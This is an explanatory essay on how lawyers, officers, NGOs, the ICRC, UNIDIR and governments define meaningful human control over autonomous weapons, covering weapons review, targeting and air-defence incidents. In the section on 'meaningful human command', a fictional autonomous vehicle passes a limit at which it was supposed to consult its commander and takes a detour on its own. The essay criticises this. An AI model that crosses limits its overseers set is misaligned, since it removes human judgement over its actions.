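# Defining Meaningful Human Control over Weapons: What Lawyers, Officers, NGOs, the ICRC, UNIDIR and Governments Contribute

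## What is meaningful human control, and why is its definition disputed?

Meaningful human control is the human involvement in the use of force that many governments, lawyers and campaigners consider necessary when a weapon can find and attack targets by itself. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation (NGO), coined the phrase in 2013, and it has been used throughout the United Nations talks on such weapons ever since. Almost nobody in those talks defends weapons with no human control at all, but the participants disagree about what the control must consist of. Depending on how the phrase is interpreted, a rule requiring meaningful human control could ban weapons that navies have used for decades or allow every weapon that armies want to buy.

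### What counts as an autonomous weapon system

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Its appearance is irrelevant, and it need not contain any artificial intelligence, as the Turkish news outlet Anews noted in November 2026.

Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) uses the SMArt 155 artillery shell as an example. A commander picks an area and fires the shell over it. The shell's sensors search that area for an object that fits a stored profile, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the weapon homes in on the first match. The commander has chosen a place and a type of target, but no human has chosen the particular vehicle. Tractors and school buses have warm engines too, and Article 36 warned that such a shell might strike one.

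Autonomous weapons existed before the debate about them began. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) gives the example of the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun developed by the US Navy that entered service in 1980. It searches for incoming threats, tracks them and fires without operator input during the engagement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often with a human supervising. The ICRC worries that these limits on place and target are loosening.

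A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in this sense if its crew choose the target and decide whether to fire. The term also excludes software that only recommends targets. Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme, detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images and passes the results to human analysts. Under Sari's test, such software is not a weapon if at least one human decision separates it from any physical effect. This holds even if the operator has nothing to do except confirm, which Sari accepts may be true of some tools.

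### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons just as it does to rifles. The ICRC names distinction, proportionality and precautions among the rules that any use of force must satisfy. Distinction means that attackers may target combatants and military objectives, such as a tank in a field, but not civilians or civilian objects, such as a school bus behind the tank. Proportionality means that they must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, as it might be if the target were a single supply truck next to a crowded market. Precautions are the steps that planners must take, so far as feasible, to protect civilians, such as checking a recent aerial image to verify that the vehicles in a field belong to an army.

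Weapons review is a state's legal check of a new weapon. Before an army buys the SMArt 155, its lawyers might ask what else gives off heat like a tank engine. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires this review, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) notes that the requirement covers modified weapons as well as new ones. None of these rules explicitly mentions human control, which is one reason the NGO Article 36 wanted a new rule.

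### From British policy to the Geneva talks

The phrase "meaningful human control" dates from Article 36's *Killer Robots* (April 2013), a commentary on British policy. On 26 March, Lord Astor, a defence minister, had pledged to the House of Lords that the operation of weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described it as "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors, without recourse to a human authority. According to the note, this would be entirely legal if the controlling system could be shown to assess distinction and proportionality properly.

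Article 36 replied that a human being always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, and that this alone is not enough. If it were, the minister's pledge would rule out nothing. The word "meaningful" was meant to require more. The organisation asked Britain to commit to meaningful human control "over individual attacks", with information, a positive human action and accountability as minimum requirements, and to support a treaty. It also objected that the ministry treated proportionality as a problem that better software might one day solve. It argued that nobody can say at what point civilian harm outweighs military advantage, that lawyers and states weigh the two differently, and that each case requires a moral judgement.

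Within months the phrase reached Geneva, where states meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Article 36 gave delegates to the CCW's November 2013 meeting a memorandum about the phrase, and urged states in a statement to concentrate on defining it (Article 36, 2013). The delegates agreed to hold informal expert talks, which took place from 13 to 16 May 2014, according to *2014 Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The chair reported that many speakers thought the notion could be useful, as quoted in Article 36's *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014* (2014).

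After further rounds of talks in 2015 and 2016, states set up a standing body, the Group of Governmental Experts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces its history. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text that all the others support. In September 2026 it agreed on elements of a possible instrument, and in November states gave it two more years without deciding whether the result will bind them.

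Even a shared description of the weapons took until that September. Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes it as covering weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system. An earlier draft had covered only "functionally integrated" components, which Sari takes to mean those the weapon needs to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery fell outside that draft, because the battery can fire without it. The group's chair said that the new wording has the same meaning, but Sari doubts it. Networked sensors and computers can work together in shifting combinations that nobody fixed in advance, and states might then have to conduct a weapons review for equipment that is not a weapon. Including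 more components in the system also makes it harder to say whose control over it counts.

### Who must control what, when, and how much

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper by Heather Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 for the CCW's 2016 expert meeting, starts from two premises. The first is that people broadly reject a machine that applies force without any human control. The second is that they don't consider a person to be in control if he or she presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts it, without understanding what is going on. Almost everything else about the definition is open to negotiation.

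Part of the dispute is over what must be controlled. The NGO Article 36 wants control over each attack, and holds that control stops being meaningful once a system carries out several attacks that each need their own assessment. Other participants speak of control over the weapon system, or over functions such as selecting targets. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), pointed out this imprecision early on. The choice matters because an army that has thoroughly tested the SMArt 155 artillery shell can fairly say that it controls the weapon, but it hardly controls the attack if a battery fires the shell into a field that nobody has looked at since the previous day.

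It is equally unclear whose control should count. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Lena Trabucco, who studies artificial intelligence and international law, describes a hypothetical strike. An armed drone prompts its operator to approve an attack on a vehicle that will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. The operator is still deliberating when the drone fires with one second left, killing six noncombatants. Trabucco expects public debate to focus on the operator. Yet developers designed the system, and a campaign planner brought it into that area and authorised it to strike in remote places. On this view, developers and planners exercise much of the control that matters before the operator becomes involved.

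Lawyers also disagree about when a target must be verified. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. Sari reads the ICRC as saying that an operator must complete this check before launching an autonomous weapon. Sari considers that impossible when the operator has specified only a category of target, because the duty applies to the particular target under attack, and nobody knows which one that is until the weapon has found it.

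States also disagree about how much human control is needed. Russia and Austria both endorsed human control at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia added that each state should decide on the forms and methods for itself, while Austria wanted legal clarity to avoid many different national interpretations. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the expert group's text should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

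Trabucco and the NGO Article 36 are opponents, but they agree that the law of armed conflict does not explicitly require human control. Trabucco infers that a weapon that passes its legal review probably does not have to meet any further requirement, while Article 36 inferred in 2013 that states need a treaty. A more careful reading of the Geneva Conventions might help answer Sari's question about timing, but it will not settle this disagreement, which is about what the law ought to be.

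### Should the phrase stay open?

The vagueness was at least partly deliberate. Roff and Moyes write that the particulars were left open to encourage conversation and agreement, and that "meaningful" mainly signals that the parties still have to define the concept together. This openness is useful because a government that rejects any new treaty can still discuss human control with a campaigner who wants a ban, even if the two would have little to discuss about the ban itself. Humanitarian law also uses other undefined terms, such as "unnecessary suffering", as UNIDIR noted in the same 2014 paper.

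The early meetings give this case some support. Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*, an NGO's account of the May 2014 talks, describes human control over targeting and attack decisions as the main point of common ground. A year later the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition of NGOs, reported that two-thirds of the states that spoke in the opening debate referred to a need for "meaningful or effective or adequate" control. This count was made by campaigners and combines three adjectives. It shows that the idea was popular, but it gives little evidence of whether those states meant the same thing.

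Critics answer that the phrase is too abstract to guide anyone. Roff and Moyes concede that designers have no agreed form of control to build into a weapon. Trabucco finds current discussions abstract and theoretical, and blames rival terms (the United States prefers "appropriate" human judgement) for a stalemate over putting the concept into practice. Article 36 argued in its 2013 memorandum that control over a weapon like the SMArt 155 depends on a small search area and a short time between launch and impact. It warned that armies would be tempted to let weapons search wider areas for longer as sensors and software improved, and that an undefined phrase would give nobody a point at which to object.

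Article 36 always wanted "meaningful human control" to be given a clear meaning. When some states called the phrase vague at the CCW in 2015, Article 36 (2015) expressed surprise, because some of them had also given assurances that weapons would always be under human control. It said that states giving such assurances should be able to explain how they keep them.

Leaving the term open seems to have helped most at the start, when it gave states a subject they could discuss before they agreed on anything else. But in October 2025, almost twelve years after the memorandum, Mei Ching Liu's *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* still listed how to ensure human control among the key disagreements. The comparison with "unnecessary suffering" is also weaker than it looks, because a court can decide what an undefined term means after the event, but someone who designs a sensor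 or writes instructions for the crew that will fire the weapon needs to know years earlier.

### The groups, and three words for what they propose

Several groups have tried to define meaningful human control. Military lawyers and officers know how armed forces choose and approve targets, and so where in the process a human decision could make a difference. NGOs such as Article 36 start from the harm that weapons do to civilians and press for new law. The ICRC works from its mandate to promote and strengthen humanitarian law, as its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* describes it. UNIDIR does research and brings the parties together, but it has no part in negotiating. That is done by governments, which alone can turn a definition into a binding rule. Academics, including philosophers, engineers and lawyers, analyze the concept and devise methods for combining what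 the other groups want.

Proposals for defining meaningful human control are hard to compare because some name a value, some a norm and some a criterion. A value is something that matters, such as safety. A norm is a rule that serves the value, for example that an artillery battery must not fire SMArt 155 shells into an area it cannot observe. A criterion is a test of whether the battery has kept the rule, such as whether it had an image, no more than ten minutes old, of the whole area the shells' submunitions would search.

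People can agree on one of these and disagree on the next. A campaigner and an artillery officer may both care about safety, but the officer may reject the norm because waiting for a clear view exposes soldiers to enemy fire. Two officers may accept the norm but argue about the ten minutes, because more can change in that time beside a main road than in an empty desert. A battery can also pass the test and still endanger the people the rule protects, for example if the image is eight minutes old and a school bus turned into the field five minutes ago.

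## What do military lawyers and officers contribute?

In an army, an officer with access to a legal adviser usually decides whether a ten-minute-old image is recent enough. Military lawyers explain the duties that already bind whoever orders an attack. Officers know when the people bound by those duties make their decisions, often hours or days before anyone releases a weapon. Some people work in both fields. Cherry (2021), a US Marine officer who teaches international law and sat on the American delegation to the Group of Governmental Experts, covers distinction, proportionality and precautions before turning to the joint targeting process.

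### Turning legal duties into criteria

International humanitarian law does not explicitly mention human control, but McFarland finds one limit in it in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*: the people involved must be able to intervene enough to meet the duties they would normally have in the operation. The amount of control required therefore depends on those duties, of which proportionality is probably the most demanding.

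Additional Protocol I requires some precautions of "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the ICRC holds that human commanders and combatants must determine whether their own attacks are lawful. A machine can measure the heat of an engine, but a person must decide whether the vehicle is a military objective and whether the machine's measurements are good enough for this attack. A criterion for this is easy to write because an investigator can ask who made the assessment and when.

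The civilian harm this person must weigh includes indirect harm that he or she can reasonably foresee, such as harm to hospital patients if the strike cuts off the power. The military advantage must be concrete and fairly immediate. An officer who aims at one supply truck beside a market can estimate both the harm and the advantage. But if the officer instead launches a weapon that will search a whole district for supply trucks, he or she can't estimate them for any particular strike, because nobody knows yet which truck the weapon will hit or who will be near it. The ICRC says the officer must be satisfied beforehand that every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. In practice this means reducing the area and the time until the possible strikes are few enough to think through.

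Lawyers disagree about how many strikes one judgement may cover. Several states, including Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom, weigh the military advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this if the strikes are related. For example, an air force attacking several radars with loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target, may count how much destroying each radar helps to break the enemy's air defences. If the same munitions hit unrelated targets, the ICRC wants a separate judgement for each. A broad reading of "attack" would let a single human decision cover dozens of strikes, so this question probably matters more than the choice between the words "control" and "judgement".

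The officer must also know the weapon. For the ICRC, this includes knowing what the sensors measure, which target profile the software compares the measurements with, and how darkness, bad weather or jamming affect the result. Crews who drop ordinary guided bombs already need such knowledge, since smoke can stop a laser-guided bomb from finding its target and false signals can send a GPS-guided one off course. Knowledge of the area is just as important. If an officer activates a weapon against troop carriers without knowing what else nearby could trigger it, the ICRC considers the attack indiscriminate, presumably even if the weapon happens to hit a troop carrier.

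Opponents of autonomous weapons sometimes call the weapons themselves indiscriminate. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) rejects this because distinction mainly regulates how people use weapons, so the issue is when commanders must take greater care. The ICRC does regard autonomous weapons as unlawful everywhere if the user cannot understand, predict or explain their behaviour, because using them amounts to firing blind. Still, on both views, the lawfulness of a well-understood weapon depends on where and how a commander uses it.

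A correct judgement about a target can also go out of date. A tank is a military objective by its nature and will still be one in an hour. A civilian lorry that an army has borrowed to carry soldiers to the front is a lawful target only while the army is using it that way, and a soldier can gain protection within seconds by surrendering or being wounded. How long a judgement stays correct therefore depends on the type of target. It might stay correct for hours for a warship on the open sea and for a few minutes for a lorry. For a person on foot, that time may be too short for any weapon that determines when it strikes.

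The ICRC says an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when the weapon is activated, because that is the last point at which a human can assess anything. Others could say that it begins only when a particular object triggers the weapon, which is closer to Sari's view of when anyone can verify a target. Either way, the duty to cancel or suspend the attack continues if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm excessive. The ICRC adds that the duty of precaution may require an army to use another weapon if that is feasible and would reduce harm to civilians by letting a person intervene. Lawyers can thus say what would make a judgement out of date, but the law sets no specific time limit, such as ten minutes. People who know how fast things move in the target area have to supply that limit.

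### What a weapons review can and cannot test

A state's reviewers should have examined a weapon long before an officer judges a particular attack. The treaty prescribes no method for this review, but Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, sets out the steps a reviewer would follow.

The reviewer first checks whether the duty to review applies. It covers new weapons, means and methods of warfare, not just autonomous weapons. Israel's Lavender software, for instance, marks suspected members of armed groups as possible targets for human analysts to check. It does not select anyone for attack by itself, but Buchan considers it a means of warfare that needs a review because its output is used in targeting. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it might not review a similar American tool. A modified weapon counts as new only if the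 change is material. Changing defensive cyber software so that it pursues attackers into their own networks would be a material change, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not.

Next, reviewers look for a rule that specifically bans or restricts the weapon, as one CCW protocol does for blinding lasers. If there is none, they turn to general rules, such as the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. They judge the weapon by its normal or expected use and need not consider every possible misuse. They must apply all international law that binds their state, including human rights law, and this can require more expertise than a commander's legal adviser has in the field.

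The reviewer can then approve the weapon, reject it or approve it with conditions. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle that carries a machine gun and selects its own targets. In trials, it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately when it drives slowly over stable ground in good weather, but much less accurately at speed, on rough ground or in a storm. The reviewer can pass these findings to commanders as conditions of use, and the army can write them into its rules of engagement. Such a condition is close to a checkable criterion because an investigator can find out how fast the vehicle was going and whether it was raining.

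The duty to review a weapon starts when a state begins to study it and continues through development or purchase until it enters service. A state that buys a weapon abroad must do its own review and can't rely on the manufacturer's. It may want to use the weapon in ways the manufacturer never considered, and weapons are not always as accurate as their sellers claim.

A review can establish how accurate a weapon is under given conditions and what its effects are, but not whether next month's attack on a particular truck will be proportionate, because that depends on the truck's value and who is near it. A review can establish even less about weapons that use artificial intelligence. Developers can't always explain why a neural network gives a particular answer, so a good test score may be partly luck. The training data may leave out the kind of place where the army ends up fighting. An enemy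 may alter a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military transport.

Buchan says engineers must convince reviewers that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, reviewers may have to restrict it to defence or to stable environments, or require direct human control whenever it is deployed. Trabucco may be right that the law requires nothing beyond the review, but reviewers could make human control a condition of approving the weapon.

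The sharpest disagreement is about weapons that keep learning in the field. GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, argues that reviewing such weapons before deployment is meaningless. The ICRC would require a new review whenever learning changes how the weapon selects or engages targets, and Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. Buchan thinks only material changes call for a new review. GIGA's objection is strong against a weapon that alters its own target selection between missions, because no committee could keep up. It is much weaker if the army freezes the software before deployment and treats every update as a possible new weapon.

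States usually keep their weapons reviews secret, so it is hard to judge how well the reviews work in practice. More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons. The United States, which is not a party, reviews them as a matter of policy. A definition of meaningful human control based on weapons reviews would therefore depend on a procedure that most states apparently don't carry out.

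### Judgement across the life of a weapon

Reviewers see a weapon after engineers have made many of the choices that determine whom it will hit. Lena Trabucco develops this point in a three-part series in *International Law Studies*, with one article each on developers, commanders and operators. Trabucco treats human control as a sequence of judgements that begins when developers write the code and ends with the operator. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* summarises the series.

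Developers choose the learning method, the training data and the interface. If the data don't represent the people and vehicles in the war zone, the system may systematically misidentify targets, and no one at the front will know why. Trabucco therefore wants lawyers involved from the start of a project, because otherwise engineers settle legal questions without meaning to.

Commanders decide whether to use the weapon. They can confine it to a certain area, a limited time and certain kinds of military objective. They are also responsible for training the unit and for monitoring the weapon after updates. They need to know under which conditions the system tends to fail, but Trabucco does not expect them to write code, just as nobody expects them to know the physics of a bullet.

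Operators guide the weapon, observe it and stop it if something goes wrong. Trabucco thinks that in some ways they have the least control of the three groups. They may have to follow a machine that works faster than they can, or stare at a screen for hours while nothing happens. In an earlier article for the Modern War Institute, Trabucco pointed out that the wording on the screen can also affect operators, who may respond differently to a 95 per cent probability that the target is an enemy than to a 5 per cent probability that it is not, although the two mean the same thing.

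GIGA warns that if programmers, manufacturers, commanders and operators each hold a small part of the responsibility, perhaps none of them understands or controls enough of the system to be legally culpable. To address this, Trabucco argues that states must specify who exercises which judgement, and when. That would help investigators, but it doesn't remove the problem, because a series of reasonable decisions can still end in an unlawful strike.

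Judgements made at one stage also can't replace those made at another. An engineer who selects training images two years before a war can reduce the risk that the weapon mistakes a tractor for a tank, but can't weigh the military value of destroying a supply truck against the harm to people in the market next to it, as the proportionality rule requires somebody to do. The life-cycle approach is therefore most useful for finding where control is missing. It doesn't establish how much control is enough, a question Trabucco leaves open.

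### The decisions before the trigger

Officers describe the middle of this chain in more detail. The military targeting process runs from setting objectives, through choosing targets and weapons, to the attack and its assessment. Merel Ekelhof described it in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), an ICRC blog post that gives the author's views, not the organisation's. The research behind the post included interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, and observation of military exercises and war games.

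Ekelhof's example is a planned night attack on a military compound by an F-16, a crewed fighter aircraft, with bombs that steer themselves to a set of coordinates by GPS. Most of the decisions come before take-off. Commanders formulate the objectives of the operation. Intelligence staff put forward the compound as a target, and they, the legal advisers and the commander check that it is a lawful one, possibly before anybody has thought about which weapon to use. Other staff estimate the likely harm to civilians, which in this case is low as long as the crew follows certain precautions. They also recommend the type and number of bombs and fix the point of impact. Someone must compare the expected harm with the military advantage, and someone sets the limits within which the pilot may act. (UNIDIR has drawn a diagram of the levels at which armed forces make such decisions.)

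The pilot then receives a package with the results. It contains a description of the compound, its coordinates, the damage estimate, the recommended weapons and the aim point, along with a weather forecast of thick cloud and heavy rain. The flight follows a standard cycle whose six phases are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess:

- **Find.** The pilot flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the compound.
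- **Fix.** Normally the pilot would now identify the target, but the weather hides it, and he or she relies on the aircraft's systems and on the checks at headquarters.
- **Track.** A building doesn't move, so there is little to do.
- **Target.** This is the phase for legal issues and for the risk to civilians. Headquarters has already dealt with both, and the pilot only has to see that the coordinates are loaded.
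- **Engage.** A computer suggests the best moment for release, and the pilot presses the switch.
- **Assess.** Since the pilot can see very little, the first report may say no more than that the bomb hit, and others have to find out what it did.

The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or carries out a legal analysis. If the final decision to fire were the test of meaningful human control, this routine mission by a human crew might well fail it, much like Roff and Moyes's operator who presses "fire" when a computer prompts it. Ekelhof concludes that the debate should focus on how the military organisation as a whole controls its critical targeting decisions, rather than on the person who fires the weapon, because that control is distributed among many people in different phases. Ekelhof also warns that a new rule based on a mistaken picture of targeting could weaken existing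 law.

In dynamic targeting, where a target appears too late for the full planning process, the pilot may take off with only the coordinates of an area. The details follow by radio and can be so brief that the pilot doesn't know what kind of target it is. Ekelhof acknowledges that the pilot's part in keeping the attack lawful may then be quite different than in a fully planned mission.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) consider it too permissive to locate meaningful human control in the planning stage, an approach they associate with the Netherlands and its idea of a "wider loop". They also criticise the search for a single formula that would fit every weapon and every use. Their first objection is convincing only for some weapons. With the F-16, people at headquarters have examined and approved the compound, though the pilot may never see it. But if the same staff, after equally careful planning,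 launched a weapon that searches the district for military vehicles, nobody would have approved the particular vehicle it destroyed, as with the SMArt 155.

Ekelhof is therefore right that the trigger is the wrong place to look for control over a planned air strike, but an autonomous weapon is still not equivalent to a guided bomb. Going through the process decision by decision shows which decision people no longer make when the weapon is autonomous. A commander who wants to use such a weapon has to compensate for that missing decision, probably with tighter limits on area, time and type of target.

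### From control to command

Some military researchers would drop the word "control". Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose treating an autonomous machine somewhat like a subordinate under mission command, a tradition that goes back to the Prussian army. The commander states the mission's purpose, intended result and limits, and the subordinate works out how to achieve that result. The researchers draw on Australian doctrine, which connects command with responsibility, authority and accountability, and treats control as a narrower authority over how others carry out their orders.

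Military lawyers and officers have practical reasons for moving away from constant supervision. It needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam, and it slows the machine down to human speed, which defeats much of the purpose of buying it. Armies also already assign responsibility through command, and *Command Responsibility* (2021) offers the legal doctrine of the same name as a model for defining meaningful human control.

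Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the proposal with a fictional rescue. A soldier is badly wounded, enemy fire rules out a helicopter, and the commander sends the casualty to hospital in an autonomous ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander chooses the middle one, which is partly hidden by trees. The commander orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and to notify the commander with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. Dust on the track slows the vehicle, which adds 2 to 3 per cent and stays within the limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's message to the commander fails to get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour when the vehicle is partway round, and approves it.

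Hepworth and colleagues see this as mission command working as it should. A good sergeant would have done the same, and the patient arrives alive. The proposal has advantages as an account of responsibility. It places responsibility on the person who set the mission and its limits, and nobody has to pretend that a distant supervisor made each decision. This agrees with the ICRC's view that humans remain accountable for the attacks they launch.

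As a standard for weapons, however, it is lower than what it would replace. The vehicle passed a limit at which it was supposed to consult a human because it could not reach one. In the story this adds a few minutes to the journey. If the vehicle were armed, with orders to search one stretch of road and report before leaving it, and the detour led through a village, the commander's approval might arrive after the vehicle had fired. Late approval is good enough for a longer journey, but it can't supply the judgement about civilians that the law requires before an attack.

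Differences between people and machines also weaken the comparison with a subordinate. A sergeant can refuse a plainly unlawful order, explain why he or she exceeded an order, and be punished by a court for a crime. Additional Protocol I expects commanders to make sure that their subordinates know their legal obligations, and there is no obvious way to do that with a vehicle. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust does not extend to machines, and want to replace it with confidence based on testing and certification. That confidence would again depend on the weapons review, which cannot test everything.

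Their case against "control" also depends on a narrow definition of the word. They define meaningful human control as direct supervision by an operator who can intervene. Many people in the debate ask for less. The NGO Article 36, for example, considered the SMArt 155's search area and flight time. Limits of that kind, set in advance, are compatible with either word.

As it stands, the new term, "command", mainly makes it easier to excuse a machine that has exceeded its orders. Letting commanders set two kinds of limit could fix the proposal. The vehicle could relax some limits, such as a travel time, to complete its mission. It could never cross others, such as the edge of a search area, and if it lost contact at one of these it would have to stop and hold its fire. "Command" might then be about as strict as the ICRC's demand that officers assess every possible strike beforehand.

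### Air defence: in charge, but with how much control?

Armed forces have decades of experience supervising weapons that can fire by themselves, mostly in air defence, and they are still buying such equipment. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, a system that detects and tracks drones and automatically aims a gun at them, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026).

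Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts examined this experience in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). They catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 air defence systems and studied several cases in which crews had shot down the wrong aircraft. They argue that an operator must understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to go wrong, understand the situation outside, and be able to question the system's output. They say automation has eroded all three, so operators can be formally in charge while having little real control. They also think that, through long practice, states have grown used to this and come to accept a lower standard of control.

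One of their cases is the American Patriot missile system. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a returning British Tornado, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming anti-radar missile, and the operators had about a minute to decide. A human authorised the launch, so the weapon was nominally under human control. But a British inquiry found that the Patriot crew's training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and given too little attention to spotting false alarms.

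This is the main evidence against the more reassuring accounts of military control, both those of Ekelhof and Trabucco and those that rely on a person's final decision to fire. Sound procedures further up the chain did not prevent the Tornado from being shot down. But Bode and Watts selected disasters, which can't show how often supervision works. Sometimes the people fail rather than the machine. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The ship's system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but members of the crew believed it was descending towards them.

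The usual reply is that training and design can correct these faults, and the Patriot gives this some support. A task force of the US Defense Science Board concluded in 2005 that the battery's operating procedure had been largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. It recommended giving operators a larger role and changing the software, displays and training. Trabucco likewise criticises interfaces that hide uncertainty or make it hard to override the machine, and the ICRC wants designers to ensure that users can monitor a weapon and deactivate it in time. An army can specify all of these measures in a contract and test them in an exercise.

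This reply addresses some of the faults better than others. Training can teach a crew how the software misclassifies aircraft and make them readier to doubt it, and a better display can show how uncertain a classification is. Neither gives a crew more time when it has only a minute to decide, or keeps a person alert through a long night in which nothing happens. When a missile will arrive within seconds, the human decisions that matter most are those made earlier about where friendly aircraft may fly, what the battery may engage automatically and when its crew must switch off automatic mode.

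## What do NGOs contribute?

Lawyers and officers mostly ask how an army can use an autonomous weapon lawfully. NGOs also ask whether there are things an army should never let a weapon do, even if its lawyers approve. They consider the attack from the point of view of the person the sensors detect. They want a treaty because an army can rewrite its own procedures at any time.

The NGOs range from the small group Article 36, which put "meaningful human control" at the centre of the debate, to large human rights groups such as Amnesty International. Scholars who work with them have written two detailed accounts of what such control should require.

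### Four elements, applied to one weapon

In the earlier account, from 2016, Roff and Moyes start with technology in general. In their view, people control a machine better if it is predictable, reliable and transparent, if the user has accurate information, if people act in time and can intervene in time, and if somebody is accountable for the result. A specific weapon makes it easier to see how much an army must do to meet these conditions. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), describe Israel's Harpy NG, a loitering munition that can fly over an area for up to nine hours, looking for enemy radars, and attack one without further human action.

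The first element is that the machine should behave as expected within known limits and fail without catastrophe. Users should be able to find out what goals it is pursuing and why, through an interface designed for real rather than ideal users. An army with the Harpy would therefore need tests showing which radar signals trigger an attack. It would also need to know what the weapon does if the enemy switches off the radar while the weapon is diving, or if it finds no target within nine hours.

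Even a perfectly reliable Harpy would be dangerous if the officer using it knew nothing about the area below it. The officer therefore also needs accurate information about the intended result, such as opening a corridor for aircraft; the technology, such as how the weapon recognises a radar; and the surroundings, such as whether a nearby airport has a radar that might resemble a military one.

Next, someone must launch the weapon while this information is still relevant, and it must be possible to intervene in time. This element would be the hardest to meet with the Harpy, because an enemy can drive a mobile radar up to a hospital in far less than nine hours. The army could limit the flight to a few minutes, or keep a radio link so that an operator can call the weapon off. Roff and Moyes also accept intervention by "another system, process, or human". That seems too broad, since a second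 computer that stops the first may prevent an accident but doesn't give any person control.

The last element is accountability. Specific people must answer for what the weapon does, and must know beforehand that they will face consequences. For the Harpy, the army would have to record who chose the search area, who launched the weapon and who could have recalled it but didn't.

Roff and Moyes apply these elements before, during and after the fighting, from design and training to investigation. But they insist that humans must have control at the tactical level, the lowest level at which somebody has to make a legal judgement. Approving a campaign plan does not give a general control over the attacks in it. This conflicts with the view that most of the control can be exercised through planning. Roff and Moyes want human control to be required partly to stop armies from interpreting the legal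 term "attack" so broadly that one judgement covers a whole day of strikes.

Their framework is more useful for finding gaps than for deciding cases. Each element must be "sufficient", and they admit that it may be difficult to say in detail how much is enough. An officer and a campaigner could agree on every fact about the Harpy and still disagree about whether a twenty-minute flight is short enough.

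### Three roles for the human

Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, try to determine how much human control each type of weapon and use requires. They first set out their model in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a 2019 working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an NGO of academics and other experts. They begin with the main objections to autonomous weapons and derive from each a role that a human must keep.

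One role of human control is to prevent failures from leading to attacks on civilians or excessive harm. Researchers trying to fool image-recognition software have made it mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A machine might make fewer errors than soldiers on average but still make some that any soldier would have noticed at once.

Another human role is to bear responsibility for what the weapon does. Criminal law generally requires that the accused intended or knew what they were doing. If a weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it, the commander can say that nobody could have foreseen it. The philosopher Susanne Burri thinks this problem is manageable, because a conscientious commander will use the weapon only where it can reliably recognise when killing is permissible, and one who uses it elsewhere is to blame for the result.

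Amoroso and Tamburrini reply in their 2021 article with a definition by another philosopher, Johannes Himmelreich. By his definition, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not occur without that order. An officer who sends a Harpy against a radar on an isolated hill may well pass this test. If the enemy could move the radar next to a school, the officer can't be confident that the situation will stay similar enough. Burri would presumably tell the officer not to launch, so the example doesn't refute him, but it shows that his solution needs strict rules about when commanders may launch. The model provides roughly such rules.

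The remaining role is to make the moral decision. A human has to decide on anything that affects people's lives, bodies or property in war, including the lives of enemy soldiers. This role depends on the argument from dignity, which is the most disputed of the three.

### Matching the level of control to the weapon

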